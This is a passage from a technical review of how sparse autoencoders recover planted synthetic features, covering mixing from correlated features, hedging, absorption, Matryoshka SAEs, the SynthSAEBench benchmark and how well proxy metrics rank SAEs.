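A single overall scale makes no difference because cosines don't depend on length. The two more flexible methods overstate the similarity most when it is low. At a planted correlation of 0.1, the full linear map overstates it by half. This is probably because a flexible map stretches the dimensions on which the two sides agree and shrinks the rest, which raises the cosine on new points too. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, since the map has only 4,096 entries and the scores come from held-out points.

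Shang and colleagues obtained the accurate result for rotation after whitening both sets of points, which means rescaling and mixing the dimensions until all have equal variance and none are correlated. If one set is an invertible linear transformation of the other, even one that stretches and shears, the whitened sets differ only by a rotation or reflection, and Procrustes alignment makes them coincide. Whitening followed by rotation therefore removes any invertible linear difference between the sets, even though the alignment step itself only rotates or reflects.

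That may suit a comparison between two real models, whose coordinates have no common scale, but with planted features it can erase the geometry being tested. If a network squashed a planted pentagon along one axis, so that some features overlapped more than others, Procrustes alignment without whitening would leave a residual. Whitening the five learned directions first would restore the regular pentagon and remove the residual.

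## Correlated and hierarchical features: matches that are mixtures

An equal mixture of two perpendicular planted features stands out because its cosine with each is only 0.71. Uneven mixtures are harder to notice. Suppose $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular planted features and a latent points along $f_1 + 0.5 f_2$. This vector has length $\sqrt{1.25} \approx 1.12$, so the latent's cosines are

$$\cos(w, f_1) = \frac{1}{1.12} \approx 0.89, \qquad \cos(w, f_2) = \frac{0.5}{1.12} \approx 0.45.$$

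A nearest-match score includes the 0.89 but not the 0.45. Feature $f_1$ would count as recovered even under Chen and colleagues' threshold, which is 0.87 for perpendicular features.

Mixing a small amount of another feature into a latent hardly affects its score. A latent along $f_1 + \varepsilon f_2$ has a cosine of about $1 - \varepsilon^2/2$ with $f_1$, so mixing in 10% of another feature lowers the cosine by only 0.005. A latent that mixes in 10% of each of 25 other features still scores 0.89.

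One-to-one matching doesn't solve this, because the latent's best match is still $f_1$. If a second latent points along $f_2 + 0.5 f_1$, the MCC between the learned and planted directions is 0.89, even though the two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with each other.

An SAE learns such mixtures when planted features are correlated and it can't represent them all separately. It may have too few active latents or too few latents altogether.

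### Too few active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, planted five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each fired on 40% of inputs, so the planted features had an L0 of 2. Feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. The SAEs used BatchTopK, which keeps the largest latent values across a batch of inputs, so their L0 can be fractional.

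An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. At an L0 of 1.8, the latents for features 1 to 4 each contained a positive component of feature 0, but no component of one another's features, even though training started from the correct dictionary. When the correlation was −0.4, the component of feature 0 was negative, and at zero correlation there was no mixing. The mixing grew as the correlation became stronger and as the L0 fell. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents barely resembled the planted features.

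Negative components are a particular concern for language models because most pairs of topics rarely appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry with a negative "Harry Potter" component.

They then planted 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11, and trained SAEs with L0 set to 5, 11 and 18. At 11, the SAE recovered the features exactly. At 18, some latents were mixtures of features, but many were still correct. At 5, mixing affected every latent, especially those for common features.

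The reconstruction loss causes this mixing. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE the planted directions as weights but limited its L0 to 5, its mean squared error was 4.88. The trained SAE, with its mixed latents, reached 2.73. Researchers often compare SAE designs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which here would rank the trained SAE above the one with the planted directions.

Starting with too low an L0 also caused lasting errors. The SAE still learned the correct features when L0 started at 20 and decreased to 11 during training, but many latents stayed wrong when it started at 2 and increased to 11. When the correct L0 is unknown, it is therefore safer to start too high and decrease it.

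### Too few latents

A dictionary with fewer latents than planted features produces similar mixtures. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging and demonstrates it with two perpendicular features and a single latent. The latent mainly tracks feature 1, which fires on 25% of inputs, always with strength 1.

A short calculation gives the approximate amount of $f_2$ that the latent should pick up. If the latent fires with strength 1 exactly when $f_1$ is present, the reconstruction error is lowest when its decoder contains

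$$P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)$$

units of $f_2$ for each unit of $f_1$. The decoder bias, which the SAE adds to every reconstruction, should contain $P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)$ units. The table compares this estimate with the experiments.

| Relation between the features | Chance of $f_2$ with $f_1$ | Chance of $f_2$ without $f_1$ | Estimated $f_2$ in the latent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
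| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | None |
| $f_2$ fires only with $f_1$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | About 0.25 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Positive at a low L1 penalty |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative |

The estimate gets every sign right. It also predicts the bias in the independent case, where the researchers found 0.2 units of $f_2$. In the second row, the latent's cosine with $f_1$ is still about 0.97, so the mixing would barely lower a matching score.

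A higher L1 penalty removed the mixing only for positively correlated features. In that case, adding some $f_2$ makes the latent also fire on inputs that contain $f_2$ without $f_1$, which the penalty discourages. The mixture causes no extra firing if $f_2$ never appears without $f_1$, or if the $f_2$ component is negative. Adding a second latent removed the mixing in both correlated cases, even at a low penalty.

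The bias also helps explain why the proof in *Sparse but Wrong* does not match the paper's experiments. The paper proves that when an input has more active features than the SAE can keep, mixing some of an excluded feature into an active latent lowers the error. But the SAE in the proof has no bias, and the proof implies positive mixing between any two features that fire together, whatever their correlation. In the experiments, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated features mixed negatively. A trained SAE can use its bias to supply the missing feature's average contribution, so the latent probably represents only departures from that average.

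To look for hedging in real language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. An old latent that had contained part of a feature should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. The old latents moved more along the directions of the new latents than along random ones. The effect was much larger in narrow SAEs but still present with 65,536 latents.

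### Similarity between latents

For real networks, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking for mixtures in the similarities between the latents themselves. If many latents contain some of the same feature, they point in more similar directions. The proposed score is the average absolute cosine over all pairs of the $L$ decoder columns:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{L(L-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(w_i, w_j)|.$$

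With 50 perpendicular planted features, this score was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The researchers repeated the test in 40 dimensions, where 50 features cannot all be perpendicular. Even a perfect dictionary then scores above zero, since the root-mean-square cosine between 50 directions in 40 dimensions is at least 0.07. The score was still lowest at roughly the true L0.

On two language models, the score rose sharply when the L0 fell below about 200, and simple classifiers built on a few latents also worked best at around that L0. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. But some of the score curves were nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the score to rule out clearly wrong settings, not to find the exact L0.

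A low $c_{\text{dec}}$ doesn't guarantee clean latents, because mixtures can be perpendicular to one another. Suppose an SAE has 25 latents for 50 perpendicular features, and the latents point along $f_1 + 0.5f_{26}$, $f_2 + 0.5f_{27}$ and so on. Every latent is a mixture, yet $c_{\text{dec}}$ is zero and the MCC, divided by the smaller dictionary size, is 0.89. In an actual run with 25 latents, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the expected L0 of 7.6, which is the average number of the 25 most common features that are active at once, but the latents still contained parts of the other 25 features.

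### Reading the whole similarity matrix

With planted features, these mixtures are easy to find in the full table of cosines between latents and features. A convenient layout has one row per latent and one column per feature, ordered so that matched pairs lie on the diagonal. If the planted features are perpendicular, a correct dictionary gives ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The latent along $f_1 + 0.5f_{26}$ has an off-diagonal entry of 0.45 in column 26. The table has to include features that have no latent of their own, because entries like this one can fall in their columns.

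When planted features overlap, a correct latent also has nonzero cosines with other features. In the earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees, a perfect dictionary has −0.5 everywhere off the diagonal. To remove this overlap, we subtract the cosines between the planted features themselves. If $F$ has the planted directions as columns and $W$ has their matched decoder columns in the same order, the remaining error is

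$$E = W^{T}F - F^{T}F.$$

A perfect dictionary gives zero everywhere. The next table shows the calculation for three possible latents matched to $f_1$ when the cosine between $f_1$ and $f_2$ is 0.3.

| Latent direction | Cosine with $f_1$ | Cosine with $f_2$ | Left after subtracting 1 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 and 0 |
| $f_1 + 0.5f_2$ | 0.92 | 0.64 | −0.08 and 0.34 |
| $f_1 - 0.3f_2$ | 0.95 | 0 | −0.05 and −0.30 |

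Before the subtraction, the last latent seems to contain no $f_2$ because its cosine with $f_2$ is zero, but it actually contains a negative amount. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this subtraction when they repeated the five-feature experiment with slightly overlapping features. Afterward, they saw the same positive and negative mixing, with a little more noise.

The corrected entries don't give the exact amount of each feature in a latent. If a latent contains $f_2$ but not $f_3$, and the two features overlap, the entry for $f_3$ will still be nonzero. When the planted directions are linearly independent, we can find the exact amounts for a latent $w$ in their span by computing $(F^{T}F)^{-1}F^{T}w$. In superposition this inverse doesn't exist, because different combinations of features can give the same direction.

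A table for 4,096 latents and 16,384 features has 67 million entries, too many to inspect by eye. A practical summary lists the largest corrected off-diagonal entry for each latent, with its sign and the feature it belongs to.

### Absorption

A latent can also have exactly the right decoder direction but fail to fire on many of the right inputs. This often happens when one feature implies another. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so "starts with S" is a parent feature and "short" is its child.

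In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) planted four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained SAEs with four latents. One feature, the parent, fired on 25% of inputs, and the other three fired on 5% each. When all four fired independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one of the other three, the child, could fire only together with the parent, the parent's latent kept the right decoder direction but did not fire when the child did. Instead, the child's latent added both directions. The researchers call this feature absorption.

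The L1 penalty rewards this arrangement. Let $p$ and $c$ be the parent and child directions, and let $\delta$ measure the degree of absorption from 0 to 1. The proof in the paper uses these weights:

| Latent | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's | $p - \delta c$ | $p$ |
| Child's | $c$ | $c + \delta p$ |

On an input with the parent alone, the parent's latent has the value 1 and the child's is zero. On an input with both, the values are $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

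$$(1-\delta)p + (c + \delta p) = p + c.$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, but the sum of the latent values falls from 2 without absorption to 1 with full absorption. Training therefore favours absorption. Part of this reduction comes from the longer decoder column of the child's latent. If decoder columns must have length one, the sum still falls, but only to 1.41.

TopK SAEs have a similar incentive without an L1 penalty. Suppose an SAE can use only one latent per input, and the inputs are $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$. It can reconstruct both perfectly with latents for $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$, but not with latents for $f_1$ and $f_2$, because the second input would need both. Chanin and colleagues found clear absorption in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 features.

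Under full absorption, the parent's latent doesn't fire when the child is present, and comparing directions can't detect this. If 30% of the parent's firings include the child, the latent has a cosine of 1.0 with the parent's planted direction but fires on only 70% of the inputs that contain the parent, a recall of 0.7. If the parent also fires with strength 1 on a quarter of all inputs, the correlation between its planted code and its latent is 0.80.

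The child's latent does show a problem in the similarity matrix, because its cosine with both features is 0.71. To tell absorption from hedging, we can compute a second similarity matrix from the encoder rows. In full absorption, the parent latent's cosine with the child feature is −0.71 in the encoder and zero in the decoder. Hedging adds roughly the same component to the encoder and decoder. This comparison is clearest when the planted features are perpendicular, because otherwise even a good encoder may need to point away from other features to cancel interference.

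Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, the parent's latent dropped to 0.22 on an input where both features had strength 1, and it did not activate when the parent's strength was 0.75. A recall score that counts any value above zero would include the 0.22 as a success, so comparing the latent's strength as well is useful. Partial absorption also appeared when the child fired without the parent 5% of the time.

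The same thing happens in a real language model. In one SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, a latent that normally fires on words starting with S did not fire on "short". A latent for "short" supplied the missing information. Its cosine with the "starts with S" direction was 0.12, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly. Removing the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent eliminated most of that latent's effect on the model's spelling answer. A small entry in the similarity matrix can therefore matter if the latent fires strongly.

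### Nested dictionaries

Making an SAE narrower reduces absorption but increases hedging. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to prevent absorption in wide SAEs by training several nested dictionaries at once. The first few latents must reconstruct the input by themselves, then a longer list that includes them must do so, and so on:

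$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert a - \hat a_m \rVert^2 + \text{other terms},$$

where $\hat a_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents. If a parent's latent is in a short list without the child's latent, going silent would lose the parent's direction from that reconstruction.

The test used a tree of planted features in 20 dimensions, where a feature could fire only when its parent did. In an ordinary SAE, the latent for a parent feature stopped firing when a child feature fired. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parent's latent stayed active, and the similarity matrix was nearly diagonal.

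Some of those small entries may come from hedging, because the first few latents form a narrow SAE. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues planted one parent feature with three children, each present on 15% of the parent's firings. They trained a Matryoshka SAE whose inner dictionary had a single latent, and varied the weight of the inner loss. At zero weight, absorption added negative amounts of the children to the encoder of the parent's latent, while at a very high weight, hedging added positive amounts. The two effects nearly cancelled at a weight of 0.25. When the children instead appeared on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's firings, no weight worked perfectly, and the best one left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging with the most common.

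One objection is that the experimenter has built the hierarchy into the method. In the test with three children, the inner dictionary had exactly as many latents as there were parents, and training started from the correct solution. The result shows that a suitable loss can preserve a known hierarchy, but not that it would discover one. The objection is weaker for the experiment by Bussmann and colleagues, who drew the list lengths at random during training, so the SAE had no information about the number of parents. Even so, the loss favours putting widely useful latents first, whether or not the data contain a hierarchy.

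The order of the latents also doesn't identify each child's parent, a limitation that *Tree SAE* (2026) notes for earlier hierarchical SAEs in general. The paper also describes a synthetic test with correlations both within and between levels. A Matryoshka SAE couldn't fully reconstruct the data, but an SAE based on matching pursuit, the method of *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), recovered the hierarchy. One could test how much of an apparent hierarchy comes from the nested loss by planting correlated features with no parents or children and checking whether the SAE still seems to arrange them in levels.

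## SynthSAEBench: 16,384 planted features and a narrower dictionary

The experiments on hedging and absorption planted at most 50 features, and each used its own data, so their results can't be used to rank SAE designs. SynthSAEBench, a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, combines correlation, hierarchy and superposition in one fixed set of 16,384 planted features that anyone can download.

### The planted features

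The directions start as random unit vectors in 768 dimensions. A short optimisation then pushes them apart, leaving an average absolute cosine of about 0.15 between each direction and its nearest neighbour. The features' base firing probabilities follow a Zipfian distribution, from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest. Their average strength falls from 5 for the most common to 4 for the rarest.

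To make features fire together, the generator draws a normal random number $g_i$ for each feature on each input, and feature $i$ fires if $g_i$ is above a threshold that gives it the right frequency. A full table of correlations between these numbers would have 268 million entries, so the generator builds them from 25 shared factors instead:

$$g_i = \sum_{k=1}^{25} F_{ik}\,\varepsilon_k + \sqrt{\delta_i}\,\eta_i.$$

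All features share the random factors $\varepsilon_k$, while $\eta_i$ is the feature's own noise and $\delta_i$ keeps the variance at 1. The weights $F_{ik}$ are random with a standard deviation of 0.1, which makes the correlations weak. The typical correlation between two of the $g_i$ is about 0.05, compared with 0.4 in the five-feature experiment on mixing.

The hierarchy creates much stronger dependence. It has 128 trees, each with a root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, for a total of 10,880 features. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree. A child can fire only when its parent does, at most one of four siblings can fire at a time, and a child's strength scales with its parent's. The first two rules reduce how often children fire, so the generator raises their initial probabilities to compensate. For example, if a parent fires on 10% of inputs and its child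 should fire on 2%, the child starts with a 20% chance, which the parent rule cuts to 2%. A second correction accounts for the limit of one sibling at a time.

An average of 34 features fire on each input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million activations, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU. According to the benchmark's documentation, the 4,096 most common features account for about 25 of the 34 that fire. These 4,096 include every root, child and grandchild, but only 1,408 of the 8,192 great-grandchildren.

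### What the scores compare

The MCC here compares directions. With 4,096 latents, even a perfect score would leave 12,288 planted features unmatched. Even if the matched features were the most common ones, about nine of the 34 features active on each input would have no latent.

For the firing scores, each latent acts as a detector for the planted feature nearest to its decoder direction. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. F1 combines them:

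$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Suppose a feature is present on 100 of 10,000 inputs, and its latent fires on 90 of those and on 60 others. The precision is 0.60, the recall 0.90 and the F1 0.72. The accuracy is 99.3%, only slightly higher than the 99% that a latent that never fired would get.

The benchmark matches each latent to its nearest planted feature and averages F1 over latents, while the MCC uses one-to-one pairs. The uniqueness score shows how much this difference matters. If it is 1, the nearest matches are one-to-one, and F1 and the MCC use the same pairs. At an L0 of 25, it was 0.999 for Matryoshka SAEs, so the pairs were almost identical. For SAEs based on matching pursuit, it was 0.83, so the 4,096 latents had only about 3,400 distinct nearest features.

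### Five designs

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds each. One design, JumpReLU, gives each latent a learned threshold and sets its value to zero below that threshold. Another, matching pursuit, has no separate encoder and picks its latents one at a time. The table gives average scores from the documentation.

| SAE | F1 at L0 20 | F1 at L0 25 | MCC at L0 20 | MCC at L0 25 | Explained variance at L0 25 |
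|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.746 | 0.793 | 0.779 |
| BatchTopK | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.753 | 0.757 | 0.792 |
| JumpReLU | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.743 | 0.753 | 0.795 |
| Standard (L1 penalty) | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.583 | 0.604 | 0.765 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.693 | 0.835 |

A random dictionary would have an MCC of about 0.15, so all five designs learned a good deal. At an L0 of 25, Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 and MCC but explained less variance than every other design except the standard SAEs. Matching pursuit explained the most variance but had the worst F1. On a real network, where reconstruction is easy to measure but there are no planted features to compare against, matching pursuit would have looked like the best of the five.

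The Matryoshka lead depends on the L0. Matryoshka's F1 is 0.15 higher than BatchTopK's at an L0 of 25 but only 0.04 higher at 20, where BatchTopK is slightly ahead on MCC. Raising the L0 from 20 to 25 lowers BatchTopK's F1 by 0.09 and hardly changes its MCC. The documentation attributes the better F1 at 20 to absorption. If a parent's latent doesn't fire whenever a child's latent does, the SAE needs fewer than 25 latents to represent 25 features, and forcing it to use 25 probably makes the extra ones fire on the wrong inputs. Matryoshka training reduces absorption, which would explain why Matryoshka SAEs do better at 25.

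The ranking may also depend on how the SAEs are trained. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four designs on SynthSAEBench with hyperparameters from another synthetic experiment. Matryoshka SAEs came last, with an MMCS of 0.31 when they kept 20 latents and 0.38 when they kept 100. Plain TopK SAEs, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't include, came first with 0.64 and 0.83.

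These numbers aren't directly comparable with the table. MMCS is a nearest-match score, and 100 active latents is about three times the planted L0. The dictionaries may also have been wider. If the MMCS was an average over all planted features, 4,096 latents couldn't have reached 0.83, because each latent would have had to match four nearly perpendicular features, with a cosine of only about 0.5 to each. But training details do matter for Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added a loss to theirs that revives unused latents separately in each nested dictionary, which improved the scores, especially at a low L0.

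### Is the information there?

No SAE in the comparison had a near-perfect F1 at any L0. Raising the L0 increased recall and lowered precision, because the SAE detected more of each feature's occurrences but also fired more often when the feature was absent.

To test whether superposition had destroyed the information needed to do better, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, using the planted firings as labels. The probes had an average F1 of 0.974, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968. A weighted sum of the coordinates and a threshold are therefore enough to detect most firings of these features.

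The comparison favours the probes, which had two million labelled activations and a threshold tuned to maximise F1 for each feature. An SAE gets no labels, and the benchmark counts any nonzero latent value as a firing. SAEs have since closed the gap. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* describes how one of the benchmark's developers had the AI model Claude work on the problem in a loop, with occasional suggestions, which raised the F1 from 0.88 to 0.97.

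One successful change was to start with a high L0 and lower it during training, which had also worked in earlier L0 experiments. Another was to replace the one-step encoder with an iterative one based on LISTA, a 2010 dictionary-learning method. The SAE computes a code, reconstructs the activation, and uses the remaining error to correct the code, then repeats this for a few rounds. With more than three rounds, explained variance rose, but the latents matched the planted features less well.

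### How high the MCC can go

The same changes raised the MCC only from 0.78 to 0.84, although one might expect latents that fire on nearly all the right inputs to have the right directions too.

To find the highest MCC an SAE of this width could reach, the developer trained only a 4,096-column decoder, using the true feature strengths as its input. The resulting MCC was about 0.87. The developer doubted that an SAE of this width could do better without a different reconstruction loss.

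A decoder made of 4,096 planted directions would have an MCC of 1.0 by definition, so neither the score nor the width sets this limit. It comes from hedging: a column that contains some of the missing features reconstructs the data better. Suppose a grandchild feature has four children without latents of their own, and each is present on 20% of the grandchild's firings with about the same strength. By the earlier estimate for hedging, the best column contains about 0.2 units of each child. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, its cosine with the grandchild's direction is

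$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 4 \times 0.2^2}} \approx 0.93.$$

The Matryoshka score of 0.793 is therefore about 91% of what ordinary training could reach at this width, and the improved SAE's 0.84 is about 97%. The remaining gap to 1.0 is real error in the directions, but a better encoder can't remove it.

### Changing the data

Because the generator is adjustable, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could change one property at a time and see which scores changed. They first put the same number of features into spaces of 256 to 1,536 dimensions, with the L0 at 25. Features overlap more in smaller spaces, and the explained variance fell for four of the designs as the space shrank. It rose for matching pursuit, while that design's MCC and F1 got worse.

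Matching pursuit picks the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. The later picks need not correspond to planted features. In a space with few dimensions, some direction will always fit the remainder fairly well. The best of 4,096 random directions accounts for about 5% of a random vector's squared length in 256 dimensions, but less than 1% in 1,536. After 25 picks, the total is roughly 70% in 256 dimensions and just under 20% in 1,536. A matching-pursuit SAE could therefore explain much of the variance in 256 dimensions with directions unrelated to the planted features.

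Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that matching pursuit overfits to the overlap between features. They suggest that other flexible encoders may do the same, which would help explain why the simple one-step encoder has been hard to beat. The LISTA experiment only partly fits this explanation, since a few rounds of correction helped but further rounds hurt.

SynthSAEBench next varies the spread of the firing strengths, with standard deviations from 0.5 to 10. A wide spread raised the MCC and lowered the F1 of every design. At a standard deviation of 10, the ReLU in the generator turns about a third of the draws into zeros, and the rest have an average strength of about 10, twice the usual value. Strong firings make a direction easier to learn. But about one firing in 20 now has a strength below 1, and interference from other features can easily hide it. Missing a weak firing lowers F1 as much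 as missing a strong one, but doesn't affect the MCC, which ignores firing.

The standard SAE has the lowest MCC in the table, but it had the highest when the spread of firing strengths was wide. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why. They describe the overall ranking as stable across their variations, and it was stable in most of them, including one with trees twice as deep. But which SAE has the highest MCC evidently depends on the distribution of firing strengths, and nobody knows which distribution is right for a language model.

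Stronger correlations between features raised the explained variance of most designs and slightly lowered their F1, as one would expect if latents mix correlated features. The effect was small, and the MCC went up for some designs and down for others. These results are weak evidence that correlation is harmless, because the generator shrinks the factor weights when they get too large, and even at the highest setting the typical correlation between two of the $g_i$ is about 0.08.

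### Testing the metrics for real models

Researchers who work on language models need metrics that don't require planted features. Many use SAEBench, a suite of such proxy metrics. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked whether the proxies rank SAEs in the same order as MCC and F1 do on SynthSAEBench. The test used 35 SAEs from the same five designs, each at seven L0 values.

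Three of the proxies could run on synthetic activations:

- Sparse probing picks the few latents most informative about a property and trains a classifier on them. Here the property was either the firing of one planted feature or a combination, such as "features 17 and 1,098 both fire". The combinations stand in for human concepts that don't correspond to a single feature.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a classifier for each of four sibling features, then switches off the latents that matter most to one classifier. The score is high if that classifier gets much worse and the other three don't.
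- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier for one feature on data where a second feature always accompanies it. It then switches off the latents most associated with the second feature and measures how much of the resulting bias disappears.

The table gives the rank correlations across the 35 SAEs. A value of 1 means the proxy ranks the SAEs in the same order as the true score, and −1 means the order is reversed. All the properties in the table involve only the 4,096 most common features.

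| Proxy | Latents used or switched off | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing did best, especially on combinations of features. On single features, almost every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, even though their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so single-feature accuracy can't distinguish a mediocre SAE from a good one.

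At its usual setting of ten latents, TPP had no correlation with the MCC and ranked the SAEs in nearly the reverse order of their F1 scores. It correlated better with the MCC (0.42) when the siblings came from the 12,288 rarer features, although this was a control expected to show no correlation.

SCR looks acceptable at its usual setting of ten latents, but an SAE that Chanin built to be perfect scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. That SAE had 4,096 planted directions as its decoder and the true strengths as its code. With 500 latents switched off, better SAEs tended to get lower scores. The correlation at the usual setting ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 when Chanin changed the firing rates or strengths in the data. But each of those variants had only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation of at least 0.90 among five items occurs by chance one time in 24.

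Chanin counts a proxy as successful if it correlates with either the MCC or F1, which is generous when the two disagree. For example, sparse probing on single features passes because it correlates with the MCC, even though its correlation with F1 is negative.

On the language model Gemma-2-2B, TPP and SCR with 500 latents got worse as the SAEs trained, and Chanin recommends against using either. A version of sparse probing with 113 data sets instead of five was the best proxy overall. The evidence for it comes from real SAEs, where its score varied by about 0.2% between repeated evaluations and separated different designs more clearly than the other proxies' scores did.

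An SAE can score well on sparse probing even if its decoder directions are wrong, because the metric uses only the encoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder columns of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that each latent added another latent's direction, sparse probing accuracy went from 0.858 to 0.857. The score on RAVEL, a proxy that edits a model's knowledge through the latents, fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

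The shuffle wouldn't change the MCC either, since the set of decoder directions stays the same and the matching ignores their order. The F1 would fall sharply, because the benchmark would compare each latent with the feature that its new direction points to. Sparse probing thus measures the SAE's encoder, while the MCC measures its decoder. The two metrics probably agree across the 35 SAEs because ordinary training tends to improve both parts together, and they might not agree for a method that improved only one.

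### Choosing an L0

The best L0 setting depends on whether it is chosen by MCC or F1. In four of the five designs, F1 was highest at or near the lowest L0 and fell as L0 increased. The exception was Matryoshka SAEs, whose F1 peaked at an L0 between about 25 and 30. MCC rose slowly or levelled off over the whole range up to 45.

Tuning a BatchTopK SAE by F1 would therefore lead to an L0 near 15, and tuning it by MCC would lead to one well above 25. The planted L0 is 25 for the 4,096 most common features and 34 for all 16,384, so tuning by either score would give the wrong L0 for this design.

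F1 falls because a latent loses precision whenever it fires without its feature. The decoder direction can stay accurate despite a good deal of this overfiring, as it did in the earlier experiment with 50 features. Sparse probing can also tolerate overfiring, because its classifier can learn to ignore a latent's weak firings. The better setting depends on the use. Detecting when a feature is present requires a high F1, but pushing activations along the feature's direction requires an accurate direction and may not require the encoder at all.

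### How easy is the easy case?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge how little is known about the features in real language models. Their planted features are all linear directions, but some features in language models may not be. The correlations and trees are simplified, and nobody knows how many features to plant, how much they should overlap or how deep the hierarchy should be. Real networks may also contain structure that no one has thought to model.

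SynthSAEBench argues that failure under these conditions is still informative. All of the benchmark's features are linear, and none of the five SAE designs recovered them perfectly, so some of the trouble must lie with the SAEs and their training. The common defence of SAEs that do badly on language models, that the features there may not be linear, does not apply here.

This is a good argument about linearity, but the benchmark is hard in other respects. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that even ten trillion random features in 6,000 dimensions would overlap less than the planted ones do in 768. They chose a level of overlap that would suit about a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The dictionary is also a quarter of the size needed, which alone keeps the MCC below about 0.87 with the usual loss. They regard this as part of the problem to solve, since SAEs for language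 models are probably too narrow as well. But nobody knows by how much, so the size of the shortfall on SynthSAEBench can't be applied to a real model.

Success on the benchmark is harder to interpret than failure. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* reports that the LISTA encoder seemed to break on language models at the step size that worked on the synthetic data. With smaller steps, any improvement was too small to distinguish from the noise in SAEBench. The developer suspected that some of the gains on the synthetic benchmark came from tuning to this one set of planted features, and planned to repeat the search on synthetic models with different properties.

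## Rare features that an average score leaves out

On SynthSAEBench, an SAE has to miss some features because it has only a quarter as many latents as there are planted features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also describes a smaller experiment in which the SAE has as many latents as planted features. Most of the SAE designs still missed nearly all of the rare features, and sometimes the common ones too.

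### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space. The features fired independently, about 20 per activation, with a median strength of 1. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so width and sparsity matched the data. They counted a planted feature as recovered if its cosine with the nearest latent was above 0.8. With a random dictionary of this size, that cosine would be only about 0.34.

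In the first setting, every feature fired on 0.625% of inputs. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance, but BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 features.

In the second setting, the firing rates ranged from about 6% down to three in a million, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About half of these features were rarer than the rarest feature in SynthSAEBench. TopK now recovered 43% of the features, BatchTopK 9% (297 features) and JumpReLU 7% (225). Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent, although the three weaker designs still explained about 71% of the variance.

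### Two averages for one dictionary

The reconstruction loss is an average over inputs, so a feature affects the loss only on inputs where it fires. All the features here have the same distribution of strengths, so each contributes variance roughly in proportion to its firing rate. Leaving out the most frequent feature increases the loss about 20,000 times as much as leaving out the rarest. A rare feature also gives the SAE fewer examples to learn from.

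A recovery score can weight features in the same way, or it can count them all equally. Let $r_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is recovered and 0 otherwise. The two averages are

$$\text{equal} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i, \qquad \text{weighted} = \frac{\sum_i p_i r_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

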